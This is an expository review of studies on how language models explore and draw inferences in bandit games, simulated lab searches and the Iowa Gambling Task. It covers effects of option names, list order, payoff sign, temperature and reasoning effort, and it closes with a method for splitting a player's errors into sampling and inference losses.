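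Some names stated a rank, such as "Highest Reward", and others relied on knowledge of the world. In the clothing story, for example, the model recommended shirts or jackets to users in a warm or cold climate. In the helpful condition, the best option had the most promising name. In the misleading condition, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options. The control condition used random six-character strings as names. The table gives the normalised regret for the clothing story, with ten runs per condition.

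| Model and reasoning limit | Rank names, helpful | Rank names, misleading | Clothing names, helpful | Clothing names, misleading | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 150 tokens | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, 150 tokens | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, no limit | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Qwen played about as well as UCB1 with random strings as names, but almost as badly as possible with misleading names, even though the payoffs were identical. OLMo did poorly even with random strings because it tried only 1.2 options on average, so neutral names don't guarantee exploration. Misleading names affected Gemini much less, but it was also the only model with unlimited reasoning, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the reasoning. Misleading rank names still hurt Gemini in a version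 that openly described the game as a bandit problem, where its regret was 0.27 with three options and 0.60 with five.

Not every change of wording has such effects. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared versions of a learning task that were about alchemy, were about acquiring skills, or used invented words, and found that the wording had little effect on performance. Names may matter most when they suggest which option is best.

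Using names as evidence is reasonable for the first choice, as when someone recommends a flannel shirt in a cold climate. With helpful names, Qwen beat UCB1 because it didn't spend rounds on options with less promising names. Rank names are an extreme case, since a player could fairly read "Highest Reward" as a statement by the tester, so the clothing names are a better test of ordinary background knowledge.

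Later choices are harder to defend. If the flannel shirt pays 25 points, it could still be the best option, as the model believes, because the model hasn't seen what the others pay. But that belief is untested, and the model would lose little by testing it. If the belief is right, trying both alternatives once loses 75 points. If it is wrong, the model can gain up to 50 points in every remaining round.

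In one of Gemini's runs, the feedback did contradict the names. The reward was 25 for the flannel shirt and 50 for a midweight t-shirt, even though the flannel was warmer. The model still wrote that the untried tank top, which would have earned 75, was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. A turn later, the model went back to the flannel shirt because it was "theoretically a better fit". By then, relying on the names was no longer reasonable. Austin and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

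The tester can state in the rules whether the options' names are related to the rewards. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses a bandit prompt that describes the rewards as related to the names and instructs the model to analyse what the names mean, so using them is part of the task. If the names are arbitrary, random strings are safer.

### The place of an option in the list

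Many models favour the first item in a list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly preferred early options as the number of options grew. This could have been a preference for low numbers, so the researchers reversed the numbering but kept the options in the same places. The models still preferred the options listed early.

According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), one study found that option labels such as "A" influence models more than position does, while another found that reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%. Researchers agree that the bias is large but disagree about its direction. *GYROval* concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for models available only through a company's interface.

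These studies used single questions. In a game, an early preference can perpetuate itself, as the lock-in from option order in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* shows. Such a preference can also produce excellent scores. For example, an agent that always presses the first of five buttons has no regret if the best button is always first, but it has a suffix failure in 80% of games if the tester shuffles the buttons before each run.

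### The sign and size of payoffs

Austin and colleagues also ran their game with payoffs of −25, −50 and −75. These are the original payoffs minus 100, so the gaps between options stay the same and a given sequence of choices has the same regret. But the models explored much more. In the crop story with random strings, the average number of options OLMo tried rose from 1.4 to 2.8. In the clothing story with misleading rank names, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15.

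To isolate the cause, the researchers forced each model to begin with the option whose name looked best, gave it a single payoff between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it switched in the next round. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the payoff was negative. Gemini showed this pattern only with the clothing names. The size of the payoff had no consistent effect.

According to the paper, models judge a payoff against an expected scale learned from text, in which positive numbers usually mean success and negative numbers failure. A simple version of this idea fits the results well. Suppose a player assumes that an untried option pays about zero and always takes the option that looks best. If its first payoff is +25, it stays, because 25 is better than zero. If its first payoff is −75, every untried option looks better, so it keeps switching, getting −50 and then −25, until it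 has tried every option. Its regret is exactly 0.15, the same as Qwen's. The experiment doesn't prove that the models make this assumption, but it shows that a player can explore more after losses without disliking them.

Dividing the positive payoffs by 100, to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, had mixed effects. In the clothing story with misleading rank names, regret fell from 0.90 to 0.35 for Qwen, but only from 1.00 to 0.95 for OLMo. *I-CALM* (2026) found that scale mattered much less for GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model that knew all the payoffs in advance. The model could answer a factual question or abstain, and multiplying the rewards and penalties by 10, 100 or 1,000 made little difference. A bandit player doesn't know the payoffs in advance, but stating their possible range in the rules would give it something to compare each payoff with.

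### Hints and warnings

Austin and colleagues warned the model that action names might be misleading, and in another version also told it to "make sure to explore". In the clothing story with misleading rank names, the warning alone lowered Qwen's regret only from 0.90 to 0.78, while the warning and the instruction to explore together lowered it to 0.19. The warning alone had a larger effect on Gemini, lowering its regret from 0.56 to 0.18 with misleading clothing names.

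But the warnings were unreliable. In the crop story with misleading field names, the warning alone raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. When names are helpful, exploring has a downside and little benefit, so in the clothing story with rank names, the warning and instruction together raised Qwen's regret from 0.01 to 0.17.

An instruction to explore also changes what the test measures. A model that explores because it was told to has shown that it can follow the instruction, but not that it would have recognised the need to explore on its own. Even the description of the game can act as a hint. With random strings, OLMo tried 2.5 options when the prompt called the game a three-armed bandit problem and 1.4 when the prompt was about crops. Testers who want to know how an agent will behave in ordinary work should avoid the word "bandit", because the agent's users won't use it.

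### Reasoning and temperature

A model that must reply with one word can't calculate averages or compare options in writing. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by asking GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either to answer directly or to "think out loud" first. In the ten-round game with two arms, thinking out loud made all three more likely to try uncertain arms and less random in their choices. In the game with four drifting arms, neither fitted tendency improved for GPT-4o mini, but reasoning still substantially lowered regret across the three companies' models. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 had the best results. A result from one-word answers therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for the same model with reasoning, and a report of any result should state how much reasoning the model was allowed.

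Raising the temperature is sometimes treated as a way to make a model explore. It divides the model's score $z_a$ for each possible answer by the temperature $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(z_a / \tau)$$

Suppose a model that answers in one word gives button A a 99% chance and button B a 1% chance at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, B's chance falls to 0.14%, and at 1.5 it rises to 4.5%. Raising the temperature is a crude form of exploration because its effect depends only on the probability the model already gives A. The effect doesn't depend on how often the model has tried B, and it doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates.

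The results are consistent with this. When Gurjar and colleagues raised the temperature for Llama-3.1 8B from 0 to 0.7 or 1, the model still had suffix failures in 85% to 90% of runs. At 1.5 it had none in 20 runs, and its regret over 500 rounds was about 35, lower than the greedy rule's 49 but about twice UCB's 18. It also gave more invalid answers at that temperature. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 for GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt eliminated suffix failures, which had affected half of the runs, but left the median reward unchanged. The model was only pressing all the buttons more evenly. Zhang and colleagues saw no systematic change in how their non-reasoning models explored at low, default and high temperatures.

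*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models in a game about combining elements to discover new ones. Higher temperatures made the models repeat fewer failed combinations, but most of the new combinations they tried also failed. At temperature 0, Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, matched the human average in the self-directed learning task. However, its runs split into a good group and a bad one, so its average was typical of neither group.

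### Checking that a result survives a change of presentation

If a tester replaces every payoff $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a$ is positive, the best option stays the best and normalised regret stays the same for any given sequence of choices. Renaming and reordering the options don't alter the game either. A claim that a model learns well or badly from feedback should therefore hold up under all three changes. The following procedure tests this:

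1. Write a reference version with random strings as names, a stated range of payoffs and no hint to explore. Fix the history format, reasoning limit and temperature.
2. Generate the payoffs in advance, so that the third press of a given option pays the same in every version. Differences between versions are then less likely to come from luck.
3. Rename the options. Use several sets of random strings, then meaningful names, first with the best name on the best option and then with the best name on the worst.
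4. Reorder the options so that the best one appears equally often in each place. Vary names and places independently, since otherwise a preference for "A" looks the same as a preference for the first item.
5. Rescale the payoffs. Multiply them by 100 in one version and subtract a constant that makes them all negative in another. Change the stated range to match, and convert the results back before calculating regret. If the aim is to study reactions to losses, treat the change of sign as part of the experiment.
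6. Run the comparison algorithms on the original payoffs. UCB's usual bonus assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, so with payoffs of 25 to 75 it becomes negligible and the standard itself changes.
7. Use enough runs to detect a difference that would matter. The margin of error is wider for a difference between two versions than for a single failure rate: about 10 percentage points with 200 separate runs of each, if about half fail.
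8. Report every version, including the worst. If one prompt was chosen from many, test it again on new games.

If only the renamed version gives a different result, the original test measured knowledge of the names as well as learning from feedback. If changing the sign of the payoffs changes the result, the model's assumptions about options it hasn't tried are the likely cause. The tester can check this by stating the typical payoff of an option in the rules.

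## Testing evidence gathering and inference separately

A result that holds up under renaming, reordering and rescaling can still be hard to interpret, because an ordinary bandit score depends on both how well the agent gathers evidence about the options and how well it infers from that evidence which one is best. Suppose an agent spends the second half of a five-button game on a mediocre button. It may have pressed the best button only twice and had bad luck both times, or pressed it twenty times and miscounted the wins. Its score could be the same either way, but it needs a reason to explore in the first case and a table of averages or a calculator in the second.

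The two skills also interact during play. An agent that misreads the history in round 10 may press the wrong button in round 11 and so collect less evidence about the right one. By round 100, nobody can tell from the score which problem came first.

To test inference alone, the experimenter can write the record of past rounds in advance, put it in the prompt and ask for a single choice. All models then have the same evidence, so differences between them come from inference. Alternatively, the experimenter can let the agent try options for a fixed number of rounds without earning anything, then ask it to name the best one for a prize. The experimenter can calculate what a perfect statistician would have concluded from the same evidence, and so work out how much of the agent's error comes from gathering poor evidence and how much from using it poorly.

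A frozen history doesn't test exploration. Unrewarded sampling does, but it removes the conflict between exploration and exploitation, because trying a doubtful option no longer reduces the agent's reward. An agent that samples well under these conditions may still be unwilling to give up points to learn something. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the same separation to design agents for larger tasks. The agent explores for a fixed number of steps without a goal, then does the task with a summary of what it found.

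### Frozen histories

Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models fixed histories of a five-button game. Unlike a bandit history, each one listed the payoff of every button in every round. One button's true payoff rate was between 0 and 0.5 higher than that of the other four. They asked the model to pick the button with the highest average payoff so far. They counted that button as the correct answer even if another had a higher true rate, so that a model wouldn't be marked wrong for good inference because of luck in the payoffs.

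GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, picked the right button every time, no matter how long the history was or how close the top two averages were. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often picked the wrong button, and they tended to do worse as the history grew and the averages got closer. This partly explains why GPT-4 had failed at whole games when it saw a raw list of rounds.

The test is narrow because the prompt specifies which quantity to calculate. Every button also has the same number of results, so the model never has to weigh a high average from two presses against a slightly lower one from forty. Still, a perfect score makes miscounting an unlikely explanation if GPT-5-mini abandons the best button in a full game of similar length.

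### When the best action depends on the situation

Harder versions of the test use a contextual bandit, in which the player sees some information before each choice and the best option depends on it. Harris and Slivkins described a room with two buttons and a television that showed two numbers. The average payoff of button $a$ was

$$\mu(z,a) = \langle z, \theta_a \rangle + \gamma_a$$

where $z$ is the pair of numbers on the screen, $\theta_a$ is a pair of hidden weights and $\gamma_a$ is a hidden constant. Suppose blue has weights 0.8 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, while green has weights −0.6 and 0.4 and no constant. If the screen shows 0.5 and −0.5, blue pays 0.6 on average and green −0.5. If it shows −0.5 and 0.5, blue pays −0.4 and green 0.5. A table with one average per button would be no help, because the model has to work out how the numbers affect each button. Random noise with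 a standard deviation of 1 makes this harder.

The researchers compared the models with linear regression, a standard method that estimates the weights and constants from the history and picks the button with the higher predicted payoff. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a small version of the game with one number, two buttons and 50 rounds. With two numbers, the GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but even GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from late 2025, did worse than linear regression.

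That comparison favours regression, because the rewards followed exactly the kind of formula that regression assumes. In another version, the rewards depended on combinations of circumstances, which a formula that only adds up separate effects can't represent. The prompt described a room that might contain an animal, a tool, some food and a coloured button, and the model chose between five actions, such as petting the animal or using the tool. Petting a cat gave an average reward of 0.3 during the day and 0.7 in the evening or at night. Using a key gave 0.9 if there was a chest on the table, but only 0.1 if there was also a bear in the room. Regression found the best action in only 70% of cases, but GPT-5.2 still did significantly worse.

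The same thing happened in a more realistic task. Given a history of 200 rounds, GPT-5.2 had to recommend one of 20 films to each of 500 users. Its recommendations earned an average of 3.46 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 4.06 for regression. Harris and Slivkins suggest that models have trouble choosing a method for numerical data and carrying it out correctly, even when the rest of the problem is in words. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but perfect scores in the simple game don't guarantee good inference when a choice depends on several things at once.

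### Code tools and summaries

If the difficulty is numerical, letting the model write code should help. In the television game, access to Python significantly improved both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4 with Python beat GPT-5.2 without it. GPT-4's run with Python took over six hours and cost about \$70, compared with less than five minutes and a few dollars without it. In the room with the animals, however, GPT-4o did worse with Python than in any other setup. A code tool evidently helps only if the model picks a suitable calculation. Harris and Slivkins tested code only on these two older models, so their results are weak evidence about current agents, which write code much better.

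They also tried three ways of shortening the history:

- keeping only the rounds whose numbers were closest to those now on the screen
- sorting similar rounds into groups and reporting each button's average payoff in each group
- combining the two, by reporting averages only for the closest groups

The prompt presented the result as if it were the whole history. In a test with two buttons and two numbers, the history was 4,000 rounds long, far too many to fit in GPT-4's prompt. With all three methods, GPT-4 was correct 80% to 90% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 60% to 85% of the time when it reasoned step by step.

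The choice of method mattered more in a larger game with five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 rounds. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it did little better with group averages than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. It reached about 50% with the closest rounds and about 60% with the closest groups, still well below regression. In the film task, the ten closest rounds raised GPT-5.2's score from 3.46 to 3.83, but ten group averages lowered it to 2.45, probably because the groups mixed situations that called for different choices.

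Summaries like these also change what the test measures. A large part of inference in a contextual bandit is deciding which past rounds are relevant to the current one, and here the harness does that for the model, so a good score reflects both the model and the harness.

### Sampling without reward

Guiomar and colleagues designed a four-button game in which pressing a button earns no points. One button is biased and shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three show each colour half the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and sees one colour per press. The player then names the button it believes is biased, gaining 100 points if it is right and losing 100 if it is wrong. In each round the game hides up to three buttons at random, which sometimes forces players to switch from a button they would otherwise keep pressing. The researchers recruited 50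 people, and 46 completed all 100 games.

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. The chance of red is 0.9 if A is biased and 0.5 if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(A \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.225}{0.600} = 0.375$$

The probability for each of the other buttons falls to about 0.208. If the player presses A again and sees green, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.5, and the probability that A is biased drops to $0.0375/0.35$, or about 0.107. Green is much stronger evidence than red because the biased button rarely shows it, so it takes three reds to outweigh one green.

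A perfect player ends the game by naming the button most likely to be the biased one. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that, with these payoffs and colours, the best way to sample is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased. This strategy succeeds in 41.7% of two-round games, 83.4% of fifteen-round games, and 67.8% of games when averaged over all 14 game lengths.

Pressing the current favourite is the best way to gather evidence in this game, whereas in an ordinary bandit it would be exploitation. A player that samples badly here may therefore be spreading its presses too widely, which is nearly the opposite of the early lock-in that suffix failures detect. A good sampling score in this game doesn't mean that a model would avoid lock-in elsewhere.

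### Dividing the errors

To separate the two skills, the researchers took the evidence each player had collected and calculated how often a perfect statistician would have named the right button from it. Call this success rate $S_{\text{Bayes}}$, the optimal player's rate $S^*$, and the player's actual rate $S$. Then

$$\text{sampling loss} = S^* - S_{\text{Bayes}}, \qquad \text{inference loss} = S_{\text{Bayes}} - S$$

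The two losses add up to the player's whole shortfall. People had a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8. They gathered almost the best evidence possible, and most of their errors came from drawing the wrong conclusions from it.

The table compares people with some of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The success rates are 68% minus the two losses.

| Player and reasoning setting | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Success |
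|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, up to 500 tokens | 5.9 | 3.0 | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini, one-token answer | 7.6 | 23.3 | 37% |

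GPT-5 at high effort and people had almost the same success rate, but GPT-5 gathered worse evidence and drew better conclusions from it. An experimenter could not detect this difference from the success rates alone.

Guiomar and colleagues ran eight reasoning models at both low and high effort. On average, high effort reduced inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. The difference in points slightly exaggerates the contrast because sampling loss was smaller to begin with, but the proportional gap is still large. Based on averages of the published figures, high effort eliminated nearly four fifths of the inference loss and a little over a third of the sampling loss. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort (2.8 points) the difference could easily be due to chance.

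Thinking longer about the final answer doesn't explain this. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final choice. Rule violations don't explain it either. Unlike people, the models could break the rules, for example by pressing a hidden button, but excluding games with invalid presses still left reductions of 10.4 points in inference loss and 3.9 in sampling loss.

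However, the test doesn't completely separate evidence gathering from inference. The best button to press is the current favourite, so a player has to infer which button that is before it can sample well. A model that misreads the colours may press the wrong button, and the resulting lack of evidence counts as sampling loss even though the original mistake was in inference. The study also used only one set of probabilities. With a weaker bias or more options, gathering evidence might require a different strategy, and reasoning might help more or less.

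An experimenter can also use the method with an ordinary bandit. After the last round, the experimenter tells the model that no more rounds will follow and asks which option has the highest average payoff. If the model answers wrongly, the experimenter compares its answer with what a statistician would conclude from the same history. The model lacked evidence if the two answers match, and misread the evidence if the statistician would have been right.

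### A fitted measure of memory

A player with an inference loss may have ignored some of the results, or used them all and then chosen carelessly. To tell these apart, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a formula to each player's choices, as Zhang and colleagues did for bandits.

In the exact calculation, each red multiplies the odds of the pressed button by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each green by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Taking logarithms turns this into a running sum, in which red adds 0.59 and green subtracts 1.61. A perfect player gives every round the same weight in the sum. The fitted formula lets the weight of round $u$, as judged in round $t$, depend on a memory parameter $\beta$:

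$$w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \text{if } \beta > 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0 \\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \text{if } \beta < 0 \end{cases}$$

When $\beta$ is positive, the player is forgetful and gives older results less weight than recent ones; when it is negative, the player is stubborn and gives them more. The fitted value for people was 0.08, meaning they were slightly forgetful. At that value, the result from round 1 would have about a third of its full weight after 15 rounds.

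Gemini 2.5 Flash at low effort had a $\beta$ of 0.26, so the result from round 1 would have 3% of its original weight by round 15. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had a $\beta$ of −2.3, so the second result had about a tenth of the weight of the first, and later results had almost none. At high effort, all eight models had a $\beta$ between −0.06 and 0.01, closer to zero than people's.

One of the published games illustrates the fit for gpt-oss-20b. After 15 rounds, button C had shown five reds and two greens, A three reds and one green, and B and D one of each. By Bayes' rule, A had a 44% chance of being the biased button, C 29%, and B and D 14% each. At low effort, the model answered C, and its entire reasoning was that C had been red twice, which happened in rounds 1 and 2. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, counted them by button and correctly chose A.

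Its method at high effort was still slightly wrong. It compared the share of reds, 3 out of 4 for A and 5 out of 7 for C, which happened to give the correct answer. But the share doesn't account for the number of presses. A button with one red in one press has a higher share than a button with five reds in six, although the second button is about twice as likely to be the biased one.

But memory was not the main reason for poor final answers. GPT-5's $\beta$ was close to zero even at low effort, yet its inference loss was 15.6 points. Another parameter in the formula, $\kappa_f$, sets how strongly the final choice follows the evidence. With perfect memory and no other bias, a player names each button with probability proportional to $p^{\kappa_f}$, where $p$ is the button's probability under Bayes' rule. In this game, such a player would choose A 44% of the time at $\kappa_f = 1$ and always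 at very high values. GPT-5's $\kappa_f$ rose from 0.67 at low effort, which corresponds to choosing A 38% of the time, to 2.06 at high effort, which corresponds to 63%.

Across the 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting, $\kappa_f$ accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. Memory mattered more for sampling, where it accounted for 27% of the variation in loss. Both figures describe correlations between fitted numbers, and $\beta$ is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random. Games lasted at most 15 rounds, so the fits also can't show how a model would treat a history of several hundred lines.

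Higher effort only partly removed other biases. When all buttons were available and no evidence separated them, the fitted probability that GPT-5-mini would press A was 59% at low effort and 36% at high effort. For D, it was 2% at low effort and 13% at high effort. A preference for options near the start of a list therefore also affects which evidence a model collects.

### Sixty noisy measurements

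A player can try all four buttons, but most practical searches have far more options than tries, so an agent has to decide whether to try something new or check something that looked good. Karim and Keon (2026) studied this choice in *Explore or Confirm?* using Wellocate, a simulated laboratory campaign.

Each candidate in Wellocate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which makes 160,000 candidates. In each of 15 rounds the agent orders four measurements, 60 in all. Repeated readings of one candidate vary around its true value, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. The simulator rejects orders for the 93% of candidates that don't work, and the agent has to suggest replacements. If it fails three times in a row, it loses the measurement. About 15% of valid orders also fail at random. At the end the agent names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true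 value. The agent starts from a candidate worth 6.87, and the best one is worth 8.76.

Noise gives the agent a reason to measure a candidate again. If one candidate is truly worth 8.0 and another 8.3, one measurement of each will put the worse one ahead about 36% of the time. With four measurements of each, that falls to about 24%. But the agent could have used the six extra measurements on six new candidates, one of which might have been better than both.

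Karim and Keon divided each agent's shortfall much as Guiomar and colleagues did:

$$\text{exploration loss} = v_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{best measured}}, \qquad \text{selection loss} = v_{\text{best measured}} - v_{\text{named}}$$

Here $v$ is a true value. Exploration loss is high if the agent never measured a really good candidate, and selection loss is high if it measured one but named another. The table gives the results for a computer-generated set of values. The re-testing share is the proportion of the agent's measurements that were on candidates it had already ordered.

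| Player, release date and reasoning setting | Re-testing share | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), off | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025), off | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (February 2026), off | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026), minimal | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
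| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), minimal | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Scripted guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made final choices of almost exactly equal value, but they played in opposite ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash measured a few candidates repeatedly and nearly always named the best of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule, and in 78% of its campaigns it named a candidate it had measured only once.

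### What the scripted rules can show

Nobody has calculated the best possible play in Wellocate, so Karim and Keon used simple scripted rules as their standard. In each round, the guessing rule uses one of its four measurements on its current best candidate and the other three on untried candidates that differ from it by one letter. Like the agents, it has to guess which candidates work. Another rule decides what to try next by fitting a simple statistical model to its own results. It used 38% of its measurements on re-tests, and its final choices were worth 7.93.

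All five models did worse than the guessing rule. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the researchers chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. The rule is still a modest standard, because it can't adjust its re-testing to earlier results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's high selection loss is stronger evidence of a fault in its play than its low share of re-tests. Karim and Keon also trained a small neural network to play Wellocate. It used only about 10% of its measurements for re-tests, a smaller share than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made better final choices than all five models in the same campaigns.

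The right amount of re-testing also depends on the problem. The researchers ran the same game with real measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, scrambling the letters so that models couldn't rely on memory. The best scripted rules used at most 1% of their measurements for re-tests in these games, because the top candidates were much further apart relative to the noise. Too much re-testing also did far more harm. On GB1, the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 were worth 1.12 and 0.84, compared with 6.09 for the guessing rule. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 6.36, but it named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns, so its lead over the rule is uncertain.

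### Why a list of untried candidates helped

Karim and Keon tested three explanations for why Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 re-tested candidates so heavily. If the models lost track of their results, a table with the number of measurements, average and standard error for each candidate should help. If they didn't know where to search, a note on how the values depended on the letters should help. If they ran out of ideas, a list of ten untried candidates similar to their best ones should help.

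The table and the note changed the re-testing share by no more than five percentage points, and raised it in three of six cases. The list lowered it by 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign, and the list raised the value of their final choices by more than 3 points.

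Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying. Fear of wasting measurements can't be the main cause, because the models still used at least 75% of their measurements on re-tests when rejected orders carried no penalty. Noise can't be the main cause either, because repeats still took up between about half and nearly all of the measurements when measurements were exact and repeating one gave no new information. The list may still have worked partly as a hint that the agent should try something new.

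The list was much less useful on the computer-generated values. With it, the best value Gemini 2.5 Flash measured rose by 0.17, but the model's selection loss rose by 0.13. For DeepSeek V3.1, the increases were 0.08 and 0.10. The models had more candidates and fewer measurements of each, so they had more trouble telling which was best. Better evidence gathering therefore improved the final choice only where the best candidates stood out clearly from the noise.

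Models can suggest good options when the options have meaningful names. Harris and Slivkins asked Mistral-7B, a small non-reasoning model, to pick ten varied films from a list of 1,682, and then had a standard UCB algorithm choose among those ten for 1,000 rounds. The algorithm scored 735 with the model's films and 570 with ten random ones. The model had seen no ratings from the user, so it was relying on what it already knew about films.

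Scrambling the letters prevents the model from using prior knowledge. When Karim and Keon gave Claude Opus 4.7 the GB1 data with its real letters, the model named the best measured variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns, presumably because it had seen the published data in training. An experimenter who kept the real letters could easily mistake this for skilled exploration.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had plenty of candidates but checked too few of them, so the researchers replayed its campaigns and replaced the last four measurements with re-tests of its leading candidates. At best, this recovered about a quarter of its selection loss. By then the model had dozens of candidates with a single measurement each, and four re-tests could check only a few.

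The main runs had reasoning off or at the lowest setting, so the results may understate what these models can do. But more reasoning didn't help in the one experiment that tested it. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-tested 7 to 12 points less and measured 4 to 7 more candidates per campaign, yet their final choices were worth 0.10 to 0.26 less. The additional candidates were mostly poor, so exploration losses rose. Karim and Keon did not repeat this experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer of the two came closest of all the models to balancing new candidates against re-tests.

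## Testing how the model reacts to losses and sets its stakes

In the tests of sampling and inference, an agent that got a disappointing result lost only a turn. In many games a bad result costs money, and the player may decide how much to risk and when to stop. The Iowa Gambling Task tests whether a player learns which options lose money in the long run. Simulated slot machines test whether the player limits its bets and stops playing. Some language models have beaten people at the Iowa task, while others have lost their whole balance on the slot machines.

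### The four decks

Bechara and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to study patients with damage to the front of the brain. The player starts with a loan of \$2,000 and takes one card at a time from four decks. Every card pays a fixed amount, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$100 | five, \$1,250 in total | −\$250 |
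| B | \$100 | one of \$1,250 | −\$250 |
| C | \$50 | five, \$250 in total | +\$250 |
| D | \$50 | one of \$250 | +\$250 |

Ten cards from deck B yield a net $10 \times 100 - 1{,}250 = -250$ dollars, and ten from deck D yield $10 \times 50 - 250 = +250$ dollars. The task is therefore a four-armed bandit in which the worse arms have the larger wins.

Deck B is the hardest to judge. If its penalty can fall on any of the ten cards, half of the players who try five cards will see only wins of \$100. Language models are known to handle rare penalties like this one poorly. In Horowitz and Plonsky's experiments, small models kept returning to a gamble with a rare large loss. In another game, where the gamble was worth more than the safe option, both the models and the people mostly chose the safe option. Giving too little weight to rare events can explain both results, but a taste for risk can't.

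### Five models and 120 people

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, reports 80-round games in which treasure chests with different payoffs replaced the decks. The models had to give a reason before every choice, as the prompt required, so even the non-reasoning models could compare the chests in writing.

The researchers scored each player by the share of choices from good decks minus the share from bad ones. The five models outscored the 120 people by 1.1 standard deviations (GPT-4o) to 2.5 (DeepSeek-R1). The table shows the choices in the last ten rounds. The trend is the slope of a straight line fitted to the share of good choices over the whole game, in percentage points per round.

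| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Bad decks | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 38% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 27% | 44% | 29% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 9% | 88% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 40% | 57% | 4% | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025, reasoning) | 58% | 39% | 3% | 0.88 |
| o4-mini (April 2025, reasoning) | 80% | 15% | 4% | 0.77 |

To see why people did worse, Li and colleagues fitted a formula for how much each result counts:

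$$u(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \geq 0 \\ -\lambda |x|^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A low $\alpha$ means large amounts count for little more than small ones, and a $\lambda$ above 1 means losses count for more than equal gains. The average $\alpha$ was 0.32 for people and between 0.82 and 0.95 for the models.

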